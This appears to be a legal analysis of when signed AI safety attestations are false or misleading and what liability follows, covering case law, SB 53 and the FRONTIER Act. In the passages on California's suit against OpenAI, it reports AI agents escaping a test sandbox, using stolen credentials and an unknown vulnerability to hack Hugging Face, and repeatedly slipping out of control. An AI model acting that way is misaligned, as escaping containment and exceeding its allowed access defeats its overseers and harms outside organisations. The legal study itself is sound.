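| Pass mark | "adequately" | On 2 March, before testing began, we decided that any success would block release. |
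| Elicitation | Nothing | Two evaluators spent four days on the test. They wrote ten prompts and switched the safeguards off. We did not fine-tune the model for the task. |
| Results | Nothing | Build 7 failed all 300 attempts and never got past step four of eight. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. |
| Release decision | Nothing | Our framework permits release on this result. I do not conclude from it that build 7 is safe. |
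| Outside testers | Nothing | Nobody outside the company tested build 7. |
| Dissent | Nothing | One evaluator objected in writing that ten prompts were too few. I have read the objection, and Annex C contains it in full with my reply. |
| Changes | Nothing | We have not changed build 7 since the test. |
| Expiry | Nothing | This statement lapses after six months, or as soon as we train the model further or weaken its safeguards. |
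| Records and signatures | One signature | We will keep all logs for five years. The head of evaluations signs with me. |

The bounded statement takes up less than a page. McCaslin and colleagues likewise found, when they wrote their own sample answers, that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria. The bounded statement is also far less comfortable to sign. A chief technology officer who read the draft entries on hazards and outside testers might well decide to do more testing before signing.

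The entry on expiry would have the most immediate effect. The statement would have lapsed as soon as the developer resumed fine-tuning, well before the release. The developer would then have had to retest the final version or tell the regulator that it was releasing a model it had not tested.

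## When a signed attestation counts as false

The original statement about Model M depends almost entirely on the word "adequately". Its replacement contains about a dozen claims that an investigator could check, from the hash of the weights to the number of failed attempts. A company lawyer might advise the chief technology officer to sign the vague version because it is much harder to prove false.

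### Four ways a statement can go wrong

After an accident, people tend to call any mistaken assurance a lie. The law distinguishes several situations.

| What went wrong | Example | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement of fact | "Model M failed all 300 attempts", when it succeeded on attempt 212 | The true result, from the log |
| A misleading truth | "Our evaluators saw 300 failures in 300 attempts", when a second team at the company got the model to succeed | The missing fact, and that it would have mattered to a reader |
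| An honest opinion that proves wrong | "We believe our testing was adequate", when later research shows that ten prompts were far too few | More than the error itself |
| A prediction that fails | "Model M will not help anyone carry out this task", and then it does | Usually that the speaker did not believe it, or had no good reason to |

SB 53 bans both false and misleading statements if they are material. A true statement that misleads can do as much damage as a false one. Trivial errors are not material. For example, few people would care if a statement got the test date wrong by a day, unless the error hid the fact that testing came before the last round of fine-tuning.

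Predictions get more protection. Since 1995, US securities law has protected many company forecasts from private lawsuits if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor cannot show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The law does not protect claims about the past that a company includes in a forecast. For example, "Model M will not help anyone do this, because no tester has ever succeeded" includes a claim about past tests that the developer's own records could contradict.

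Opinions are the hardest to classify, and "our testing was adequate" is mostly an opinion.

### When an opinion misleads

The leading American case on opinions in formal company documents is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement, the disclosure document that US law requires. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts complied with federal and state law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers.

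Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements and misleading omissions in registration statements. They argued that the opinion was wrong, not that anyone had lied, and pointed out that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability.

An appeals court had accepted that an opinion could be an untrue statement of fact merely because it was wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed. A person who gives an opinion admits the possibility of error, so an honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact when events prove it wrong. But the Court held that an opinion can still create liability in three ways:

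- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact. If a company believes its televisions are the sharpest on sale "because we use a patented technology", it had better have the patent.
- It omits facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the statement.

The omission rule matters most for safety attestations because it lets a critic challenge an opinion the speaker sincerely held. The Court explained, in a passage quoted in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*, that an investor expects an opinion about legal compliance to rest on "some meaningful legal inquiry" and not on intuition, "however sincere". The investor also expects the opinion to fit the information the company had at the time.

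The Court limited this rule in two ways. First, a company does not have to mention every fact that points the other way, because readers know that people weigh competing facts when they form opinions. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion, gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal while six senior colleagues approve it. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the doubts later proved right. Second, investors who sue have to identify particular missing facts, and cannot just complain that the company never explained its reasons. The Court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone, and sent that question back to the lower courts.

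*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it does not bind a court judging a safety attestation, but its reasoning probably carries over. The Supreme Court drew on the common law of misrepresentation, under which a person who gives an opinion may imply that they know enough to justify it. The Court also relied on the formality of registration statements, and a signed statement to a regulator is at least as formal. However, a regulator who can demand the records may be less entitled than an ordinary investor to assume what is in them, which would favour developers.

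### "We believe our testing was adequate"

If Model M's chief technology officer had signed this sentence instead, it would be difficult to prove that the officer did not believe it, partly because "adequate" has several meanings. An officer who thought 300 attempts were too few to detect the hazard could still sincerely believe that the company had followed its framework, and could later claim to have meant only that by "adequate". The bounded statement rules out this defence because it specifies which standard the developer applied.

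False factual claims are easier to find, especially in the original sentence. An ordinary reader would take "catastrophic risk" to include cyberattacks and loss of human control, but the evaluators tested for neither. A critic could point this out without settling how much testing is enough, and the phrase is probably the weakest point in the statement.

A regulator would probably also infer from the opinion that the officer had looked at the results, that the tests concerned the version on sale, and that the people who ran them were broadly satisfied. Only two evaluators tested Model M, and one of them objected in writing. That is very different from one junior lawyer disagreeing with six senior ones, and a court could reasonably find that omitting the objection made the opinion misleading. The bounded statement avoids this problem by disclosing the objection.

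Omitting "we believe", as the original does, would probably not make the sentence a pure statement of fact, because "adequately" still expresses a judgement. The omission might slightly weaken the developer's position, since a reader may expect a firmer basis for an unhedged claim.

The requirement to identify particular missing facts is hard for outsiders to meet. A journalist who suspects that Model M's testing was poor cannot see the prompts, the objection or the officer's emails, but a regulator with a right to inspect the records could find all of them. The power to inspect may therefore matter as much as the ban on misleading statements.

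### How much fault the law requires

A false statement may not be enough to make the signatory or company punishable. The fault standard determines what they must also have known or failed to find out. These standards can be ranked by how much the accuser must prove.

| Fault standard | What makes a false statement punishable | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The statement was false or misleading | Section 11, for the company that issues the shares; false registration details under the FRONTIER Act |
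| Failure of reasonable care | A careful person would have found out | Section 11, in effect, for directors; SB 53, in effect |
| Recklessness | The speaker ignored an obvious danger that the statement was false | Most civil suits for securities fraud |
| Knowledge | The speaker knew it was false | FRONTIER Act transparency reports; section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, lower tier |
| Wilfulness | The speaker knew it was false and, roughly, knew that making it was unlawful | Section 906, upper tier |

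The same document can be subject to two standards of liability. Under section 11, the company that issues the shares is liable for a false registration statement even if it was careful, but its directors can generally avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reason to believe the statement.

California's SB 53 bans false statements in wording that resembles strict liability, but it makes an exception for statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer's executives sincerely believed a false statement but never checked it, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, so the exception would not protect the company. In practice, the exception brings the law close to a standard of reasonable care.

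The federal FRONTIER Act has almost the same exception but first requires that the developer made the inaccurate statement "knowingly". The exception will therefore rarely apply, since a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate has rarely made it in good faith. It might still cover a company that knowingly simplifies a technical result so that the public can follow it. California could penalise a developer that honestly failed to check whether its statement was accurate, but the federal bill would not.

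The U.S. House bill is stricter about simpler facts. A large developer that gives a false address in its registration faces a daily penalty, and the bill does not mention what the developer knew. By contrast, the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that wilful violations of the bill's emergency orders against dangerous models would be crimes.

The argument for a low standard of fault is that it gives executives a reason to ask questions. If a statement counts as false only when the signer knew it was false, an officer is legally safer knowing less. The argument for a high standard is that honest people make mistakes in a young field, and a competent officer might refuse to sign if any error brought a penalty. Strict liability would be especially odd for a claim that an evaluation was "adequate", because experts may never agree on whether the claim was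 true.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this conflict by setting a different standard for each kind of claim. A developer can get the hash, the test date and the number of attempts right every time, so strict liability for errors in them would be fair. A reasonable-care standard suits claims about which hazards the evaluators covered. For the final judgement that the testing was enough, lawmakers would do better to require disclosure of its basis and to punish signatories who did not believe what they signed.

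### What prosecutors have to prove

The SEC adopted its officer certification in 2002 under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and enforces it in civil proceedings. Section 906 of the same act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a second, shorter statement that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet those requirements faces criminal penalties of up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so wilfully.

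The phrase "based on my knowledge" in the section 302 certification seems to encourage officers to stay ignorant. The certification's statement about internal procedures partly counters this, because an officer who knew nothing because the company had no working procedures may have signed a false statement about them. A safety attestation with the same phrase but no statement about procedures would lack this protection.

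Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged with false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Managers at HealthSouth, the Alabama hospital company he founded, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified against him, and jurors heard recordings that one of them had secretly made for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these subordinates had run the fraud without his knowledge and blamed him to get lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

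Nobody disputed that Scrushy had signed the reports. The prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what he knew when he signed them, and they relied heavily on witnesses with a motive to lie. This was only one verdict, and Scrushy had strong local support. Four years later, a state judge in a shareholder suit, applying the lower civil standard of proof, found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and taken part in it. The section 906 charge was much easier to prove against Weston Smith, one of the five finance chiefs, because Smith admitted it.

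At Model M's developer, the best evidence of knowledge would be a reply from the chief technology officer to the evaluator's objection. Without one, a prosecutor might have to rely on the evaluator's memory of a conversation, which the officer could deny.

The SEC has an easier task in civil cases, but how much easier is unsettled. It sued the chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, a California water-treatment company, over certified reports that allegedly included revenue from sham sales. The officers won at trial, but in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) the federal appeals court for the western states set that judgment aside. It held that an officer can violate the certification rule by signing a false certificate as well as by failing to sign one. According to a summary on JD Supra, the court held that officers may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification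 is accurate".

Fourteen years after the SEC adopted the rule, the majority declined to decide what mental state a violation requires. It cited another appeals court's view that related rules require no intent to deceive, while a concurring judge would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. Lawmakers who want AI developers to sign attestations could avoid this uncertainty by writing the fault standard into the law.

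### When no single person knows

Executives of large companies cannot check everything they sign for, so many ask the managers below them to sign certificates too. The head of evaluations at Model M's developer might certify the test results to the chief technology officer, and each evaluator might certify part of them to the head. This gives staff a formal chance to raise problems and later shows investigators who knew what, but the officer at the top can also use the certificates to deflect blame. A lower certificate is only useful if it contains facts, because "testing was adequate" is as vague coming from a manager as it is from the officer.

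Relying on subordinates is reasonable until the officer has a reason to doubt them. American courts also treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the person must believe a fact is highly likely to be true and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. If the chief technology officer had heard that an evaluator was unhappy and told the head of evaluations not to forward any objections, that might count as knowledge. An officer who never thought to ask would be careless at most.

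The facts may also be spread across employees, so that nobody at the company knows enough to see that a statement is false. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew to decide whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in fraud cases, and usually look for at least one person with a guilty mind. So if one evaluator knew the prompts were weak and an engineer knew fine-tuning had made the model more capable, it is uncertain whether the company "knew" its statement was misleading.

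Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an honest mistake can turn into concealment. The aircraft's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down. The group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that set pilot training requirements understood that MCAS operated only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing later extended it to much lower speeds, such as those after take-off. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft noticed this in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

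Boeing admitted in 2021 that these two pilots had then kept the change from the FAA group, which left MCAS out of its final report on training. MCAS was also missing from airlines' manuals. It contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Prosecutors held the company responsible for what the two employees did, although they found that senior management had not facilitated it. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022, after defence lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in 2025, after the company reached a new agreement with prosecutors.

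Before the simulator session, the engineers knew about the change and the pilot knew what the FAA had heard. A senior executive who attested then that the FAA had accurate information would have been sincere but wrong. The description in the regulator's files was also out of date, as it was for Model M when its developer continued fine-tuning after the tests. Requiring engineers to tell whoever deals with the regulator about each significant change would have addressed both problems better than an executive's signature.

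### Five versions of Model M

The statement that Model M "was adequately evaluated for catastrophic risk" can be a lie or perfectly proper, depending on the circumstances. If the developer also includes it in the transparency report it publishes on release, both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's ban would apply. Both rules bind the developer, not the officer personally.

| What happened | False or misleading? | Violation of SB 53? | Violation of the FRONTIER Act? |
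|---|---|---|---|
| The officer lied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The officer did not ask | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Staff knew and did not report upward | Yes | Probably | Depends on whose knowledge counts |
| The tests were sound but harm followed | No | No | No |
| The model changed after signing | Yes, from release | Probably | Yes, if those who published it knew |

**The officer lied.** The chief technology officer reads the objection, agrees with it in an email to a friend, and signs anyway because the launch is a week away. The stated opinion is false under *Omnicare* because the officer does not hold it. The email proves that the officer did not hold it; without the email, the officer could claim to have considered and rejected the objection.

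Suppose the officer trusts the team and signs without asking questions or looking at any records. The opinion is sincere, but a reader would expect it to rest on some inquiry. California's exception would probably not apply, because it is not reasonable to vouch for an evaluation without looking at it. Under the federal bill the developer would probably be safe, unless the officer had deliberately avoided the facts or someone else's knowledge counted against the company.

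**Staff knew and did not report upward.** Model M succeeds once, and the team leader deletes that attempt from the log. The officer asks for the log, questions the team and finds no problem. The officer has personally done nothing wrong, but the company is in a weaker position because the law often treats an employer as knowing what its employees learn through their work. If a court considered only what the officer knew, it would clear the company, and this would reward companies whose staff withhold bad news from their superiors.

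**The tests were sound but harm followed.** In this version, the developer tested the final model for every hazard it had reason to expect and brought in skilled outsiders. Eight months later, somebody uses a trick that nobody had foreseen to cause a disaster with Model M. The statement was true when signed, and the disaster doesn't make it false. Persuading people of that afterwards is difficult, because a danger looks more obvious once it has happened. Dated records of what the testers tried protect an honest signatory better than any wording in the statement. The developer may still owe damages for the harm, even though its statement was true.

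**The model changed after signing.** The statement was true of the tested version when the officer signed it. Courts applying Section 11 judge a registration statement as of the moment it takes effect, and a similar rule would clear the officer's letter to the regulator. But the transparency report is a new statement about the fine-tuned version. If the developer copies the old sentence into it, readers will assume that the evaluators tested that version. The letter might have been misleading from the start if the officer already knew that the developer planned two more weeks of fine-tuning.

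### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about how to read a company's own rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place before release.

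OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also said that the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

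SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework and separately bans false or misleading statements about compliance. A spokesperson's statement to Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" could fall under that ban. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false statements. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework but found the reading reasonable, the statement would be protected, but the failure to follow the framework might still be a violation.

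On the public facts, the allegation that OpenAI made a misleading statement looks weaker than the allegation that it broke its framework. OpenAI expressed confidence, named the kind of evidence behind it, and has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. A reader could see how uncertain the basis was, which is roughly what *Omnicare* requires. The framework allegation is harder to dismiss because a company that may interpret its own unclear rules after the fact can almost always find a reading under which it complied. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

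### California's suit over OpenAI's assurances

The second dispute is about how OpenAI conducted its testing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

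California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

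The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. The first claim rests on a California statute that covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The second concerns the danger that the testing allegedly posed to everyone with a computer connected to the internet, and it could succeed even if every assurance OpenAI gave was true. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants an order against the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties.

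OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had since published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Most of this describes what OpenAI did after July, so it does not address the allegation that the company's earlier assurances were misleading.

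The assurances in the complaint's introduction are not signed attestations, but they raise the same questions. "Constant oversight" is close to a statement of fact, and monitoring records could prove it false. "Appropriate safeguards" is an opinion, and to judge it a court would need to know what OpenAI's staff had checked and what they had already seen go wrong. The complaint's opening pages mostly paraphrase the assurances, and whether each one counts as fact or opinion could depend on the exact words.

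Fault may matter less under the unfair competition statute than under SB 53, because to prove deception the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that the company intended it to. The complaint still alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Those verbs describe different levels of fault, since staff who ignored the signs were at least reckless, while staff who missed them may only have been careless.

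The date of an assurance also matters. One given in early 2026 may have been reasonable, but repeating it in July, after staff had seen agents escape, would be much harder to defend. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI has answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, the state will have to get the internal records through the court before it can compare each assurance with what people at the company knew when they gave it.

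## Penalties and liability for a false attestation

If a court finds that the statement about Model M was false, the amount the developer pays will depend largely on who relied on it. If the statement was a public claim about catastrophic risk, the company could owe up to $1 million in California. If a federal agency paid for Model M because of the statement, the company could owe three times the agency's loss. If the statement kept the share price of a large listed company artificially high, investors could claim billions.

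### Fines under the AI statutes

The penalty clause in California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue. The clause covers large developers that make false or misleading statements, fail to publish required documents, fail to report incidents or break their own frameworks. SB 53 also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for those that do.

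A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act also caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but raises the cap to $3 million for later ones.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million maximum but counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. The U.S. Attorney General could sue, as could the attorneys general of states that opt in to receive developers' reports.

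The maximum penalty for a false statement in a model report depends on how many days the violation lasts. If it ends on the day of publication, the maximum is $1 million. If it continues while the report stays online uncorrected, the maximum for a year is $365 million. The bill doesn't define when the violation ends, and Congress could settle this by adding a duty to correct.

The bill is stricter about the summary of an outside assessment that the largest developers must send to the Commerce Department. A material misrepresentation or omission in that summary carries the same daily fine, but the rule against it, unlike the one for model reports, contains no reference to what the developer knew.

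The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose this fine for misleading answers to its requests for information, even if the provider was only negligent.

All these fines apply to companies. An officer who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency can also go to prison, usually for up to five years, under a criminal statute that is not specific to AI.

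### Older laws against deceiving the public

California's unfair competition law, which the state is using against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than the maximum under SB 53, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A developer that repeats a false safety claim in thousands of sales documents may therefore face larger penalties under this law than under SB 53.

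Private plaintiffs can use the same law to seek court orders and the return of their money, but not penalties. To sue, they generally must have lost money or property themselves. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control.

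Florida has sued both OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and that it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports the state attorney general's claim that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. The suit does not depend on Altman having signed a safety attestation, so refusing to sign one would not necessarily protect an executive from being sued.

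Laws like these can also give some force to voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. But a company that falsely told customers it was keeping the commitment could face a deception claim.

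### When the government is the customer

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against cheating the US government out of money. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government recovers three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the proceeds. Suppose an agency pays $30 million for a year's use of Model M under a contract that requires adequate safety evaluation. If the court decides that the agency would have paid nothing for an untested model, the damages triple to $90 million, and the evaluator who objected could receive at least $13.5 million. The developer would reply that the agency got a working model and lost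 very little.

*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) is the leading case on which falsehoods create liability under the False Claims Act. A teenager in Massachusetts died after a reaction to a drug prescribed at a mental health clinic, and her parents learned that many of the staff were unlicensed and unsupervised. The clinic had billed the state's Medicaid programme using codes that implied qualified staff. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes the service but doesn't disclose that the provider broke a requirement, and that omission makes the description misleading.

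The Court also required that the breach be material, and called this test demanding. A breach isn't material just because the contract labels the requirement a condition of payment. If the government usually pays in full despite knowing about such a breach, that is strong evidence that the breach is not material. An agency that learned of the evaluator's objection and renewed the contract anyway would badly damage its own case.

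Vague wording gives a signatory only limited protection under the False Claims Act. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies argued that they could not have knowingly misreported their "usual and customary" prices because the phrase was ambiguous. The Supreme Court disagreed because knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant believed. If the officer who signed Model M's attestation thought the testing was inadequate, it would not help that a lawyer later found a more favorable reading of "adequately."

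The closest precedent for a safety attestation concerns cybersecurity. In 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported that it scored 104 on a government security standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle this and related allegations, and a whistleblower received a share of the money.

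This case was unusually easy because the company had reported a number on a defined scale, and Model M's statement includes neither. The Act also requires a link to government money, so it would not cover a letter to a regulator that was not buying anything. Still, a federal buyer could write the bounded statement into its contract to make triple damages and an incentive for whistleblowers available without a new AI law.

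### When investors rely on the statement

Anthropic's safety statements have carried a new risk since the company listed its shares in November 2026. Its prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

Such warnings make it hard for investors to claim they weren't told AI was dangerous. They give a company less protection when it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a suit against Facebook on this theory. If Model M's developer warned investors that its tests "may not detect every hazard" when one team had already seen the model succeed, the warning could itself be misleading.

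Buyers can sue the company under section 11 for false statements in the registration documents without proving intent or carelessness. They recover their loss, measured from the price they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. Each dollar by which a false statement reduced the shares' value below $83 could therefore cost the company about $980 million. But the shares were about 45% above the offering price on 4 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so they would have to fall by almost a third before section 11 damages began.

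Later statements fall under the general ban on securities fraud. Investors must show that a statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker was at least reckless, and that the truth lowered the share price when it came out. They usually do not have to prove that they read the statement, because courts presume that the price of widely traded stock reflects public information. That presumption would cover a published transparency report but not a confidential letter to a regulator.

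A company can face securities fraud claims over a statement it wrote for customers. In 2024 a federal judge let the SEC pursue SolarWinds, a software company, and its security chief over a description of security practices on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on whether the description was fraudulent. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing reassured the public about the aircraft although an internal review had found a safety issue with its MCAS flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors, and its former chief executive paid $1 million. Neither admitted the SEC's findings.

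Securities law strongly deters false attestations but is a poor remedy for the public. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Damages under securities law likewise go to investors. If Model M helped someone poison a city, shareholders could sue for the fall in the share price, but the people poisoned would have to sue under other laws.

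### When people get hurt

Injured people can sue for negligence whether or not anyone signed an attestation. They have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. For Model M, they would probably argue that a careful developer would have retested the model after fine-tuning it for two more weeks. Causation is likely to be harder to prove. They would have to show that the new test would have revealed the danger and stopped the release, and that the attacker's crime does not relieve the developer of responsibility.

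An attestation can help the victims here because it is a dated record of what the developer thought adequate testing involved. If the developer's actual testing fell short of that, the shortfall is evidence of carelessness. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, have legal force in this way, because American courts ask what practice was reasonable.

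Victims may also be able to sue over the false statement itself, even if they never saw it. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for a colleague and left out complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old student alleged that he molested her there. The California Supreme Court let her sue the officials' districts, even though she had not relied on the letters herself, because the school that hired him had relied on them and the danger to students was foreseeable.

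By the same reasoning, someone whom Model M helped to injure could argue that a California regulator did not inspect because it relied on the officer's letter. This argument is weak, because a regulator with no power to stop the release may not have relied on the letter in any way that mattered. It would be stronger under a law that lets the regulator delay a release, but would probably fail if the letter went to a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to sue over lies told to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because policing fraud on a federal agency is the agency's job.

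Product liability depends less on what the company knew than on whether the product was defective. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Under those rules, a court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, so a developer that no longer has its test logs may lose the case.

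### Whether a true attestation protects the developer

If everything in the attestation was true and Model M caused a disaster anyway, the developer has a complete defense against a charge of false statement. Against a negligence claim, it has only some useful evidence, because American courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence that a company was careful, not as proof.

Two Supreme Court cases involving the medical device maker Medtronic show when federal review protects a company from state lawsuits. Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had allowed the device to be sold because it was substantially equivalent to older ones, a review that took about 20 hours on average. Federal law barred states from adding to certain federal requirements for medical devices, and Medtronic argued that this blocked Lohr's suit. In *Medtronic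 v. Lohr* (1996), the Court rejected the argument because the FDA had checked the device's similarity to other products, not its safety.

Charles Riegel was injured when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst during heart surgery. This device had gone through premarket approval, a process in which the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours per device weighing safety and effectiveness, then required the maker to keep to the approved design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that the same federal law blocked his claims. Patients can still sue if a company broke the federal requirements.

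| | *Lohr* | *Riegel* | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government reviewed | Similarity to older devices | Safety and effectiveness | Nothing before release |
| Typical length of review | 20 hours | 1,200 hours | None |
| Protection from injury suits | No | Yes, for most claims | None, by analogy |

The comparison suggests that a developer's own signature should give it little protection from liability. When the FDA approves a device, an official has weighed the risk on the public's behalf, and a jury that reweighs it could undo that decision. Nobody outside the company weighed the risk of Model M on the public's behalf.

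Thorough review does not automatically bring immunity, however. New drugs also go through extensive FDA review, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label. Congress had expressly barred state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. For AI, the wording of a future federal statute will therefore matter as much as how thorough the government's review is. The FRONTIER Act would still let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, probably including ordinary negligence law.

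The practical value of a true attestation comes from the records behind it. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough documentation of safety governance can reduce nuclear operators' liability exposure and improve their access to insurance. Model M's one-sentence statement would give an insurer almost nothing to assess.

### Immunity, safe harbours and strict liability

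Lawmakers can change how much an attestation protects a developer, and some proposals would increase that protection while others would limit it. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that would have developers certify each year that they had complied with their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The framework opposes giving developers legal protection in return, stating that compliance with a federal regime should not bring "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law.

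The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills for state legislatures that would make it easier to sue developers. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider how thorough and independent the testing was, and whether the developer retested the model after fine-tuning. Compliance with regulations or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim.

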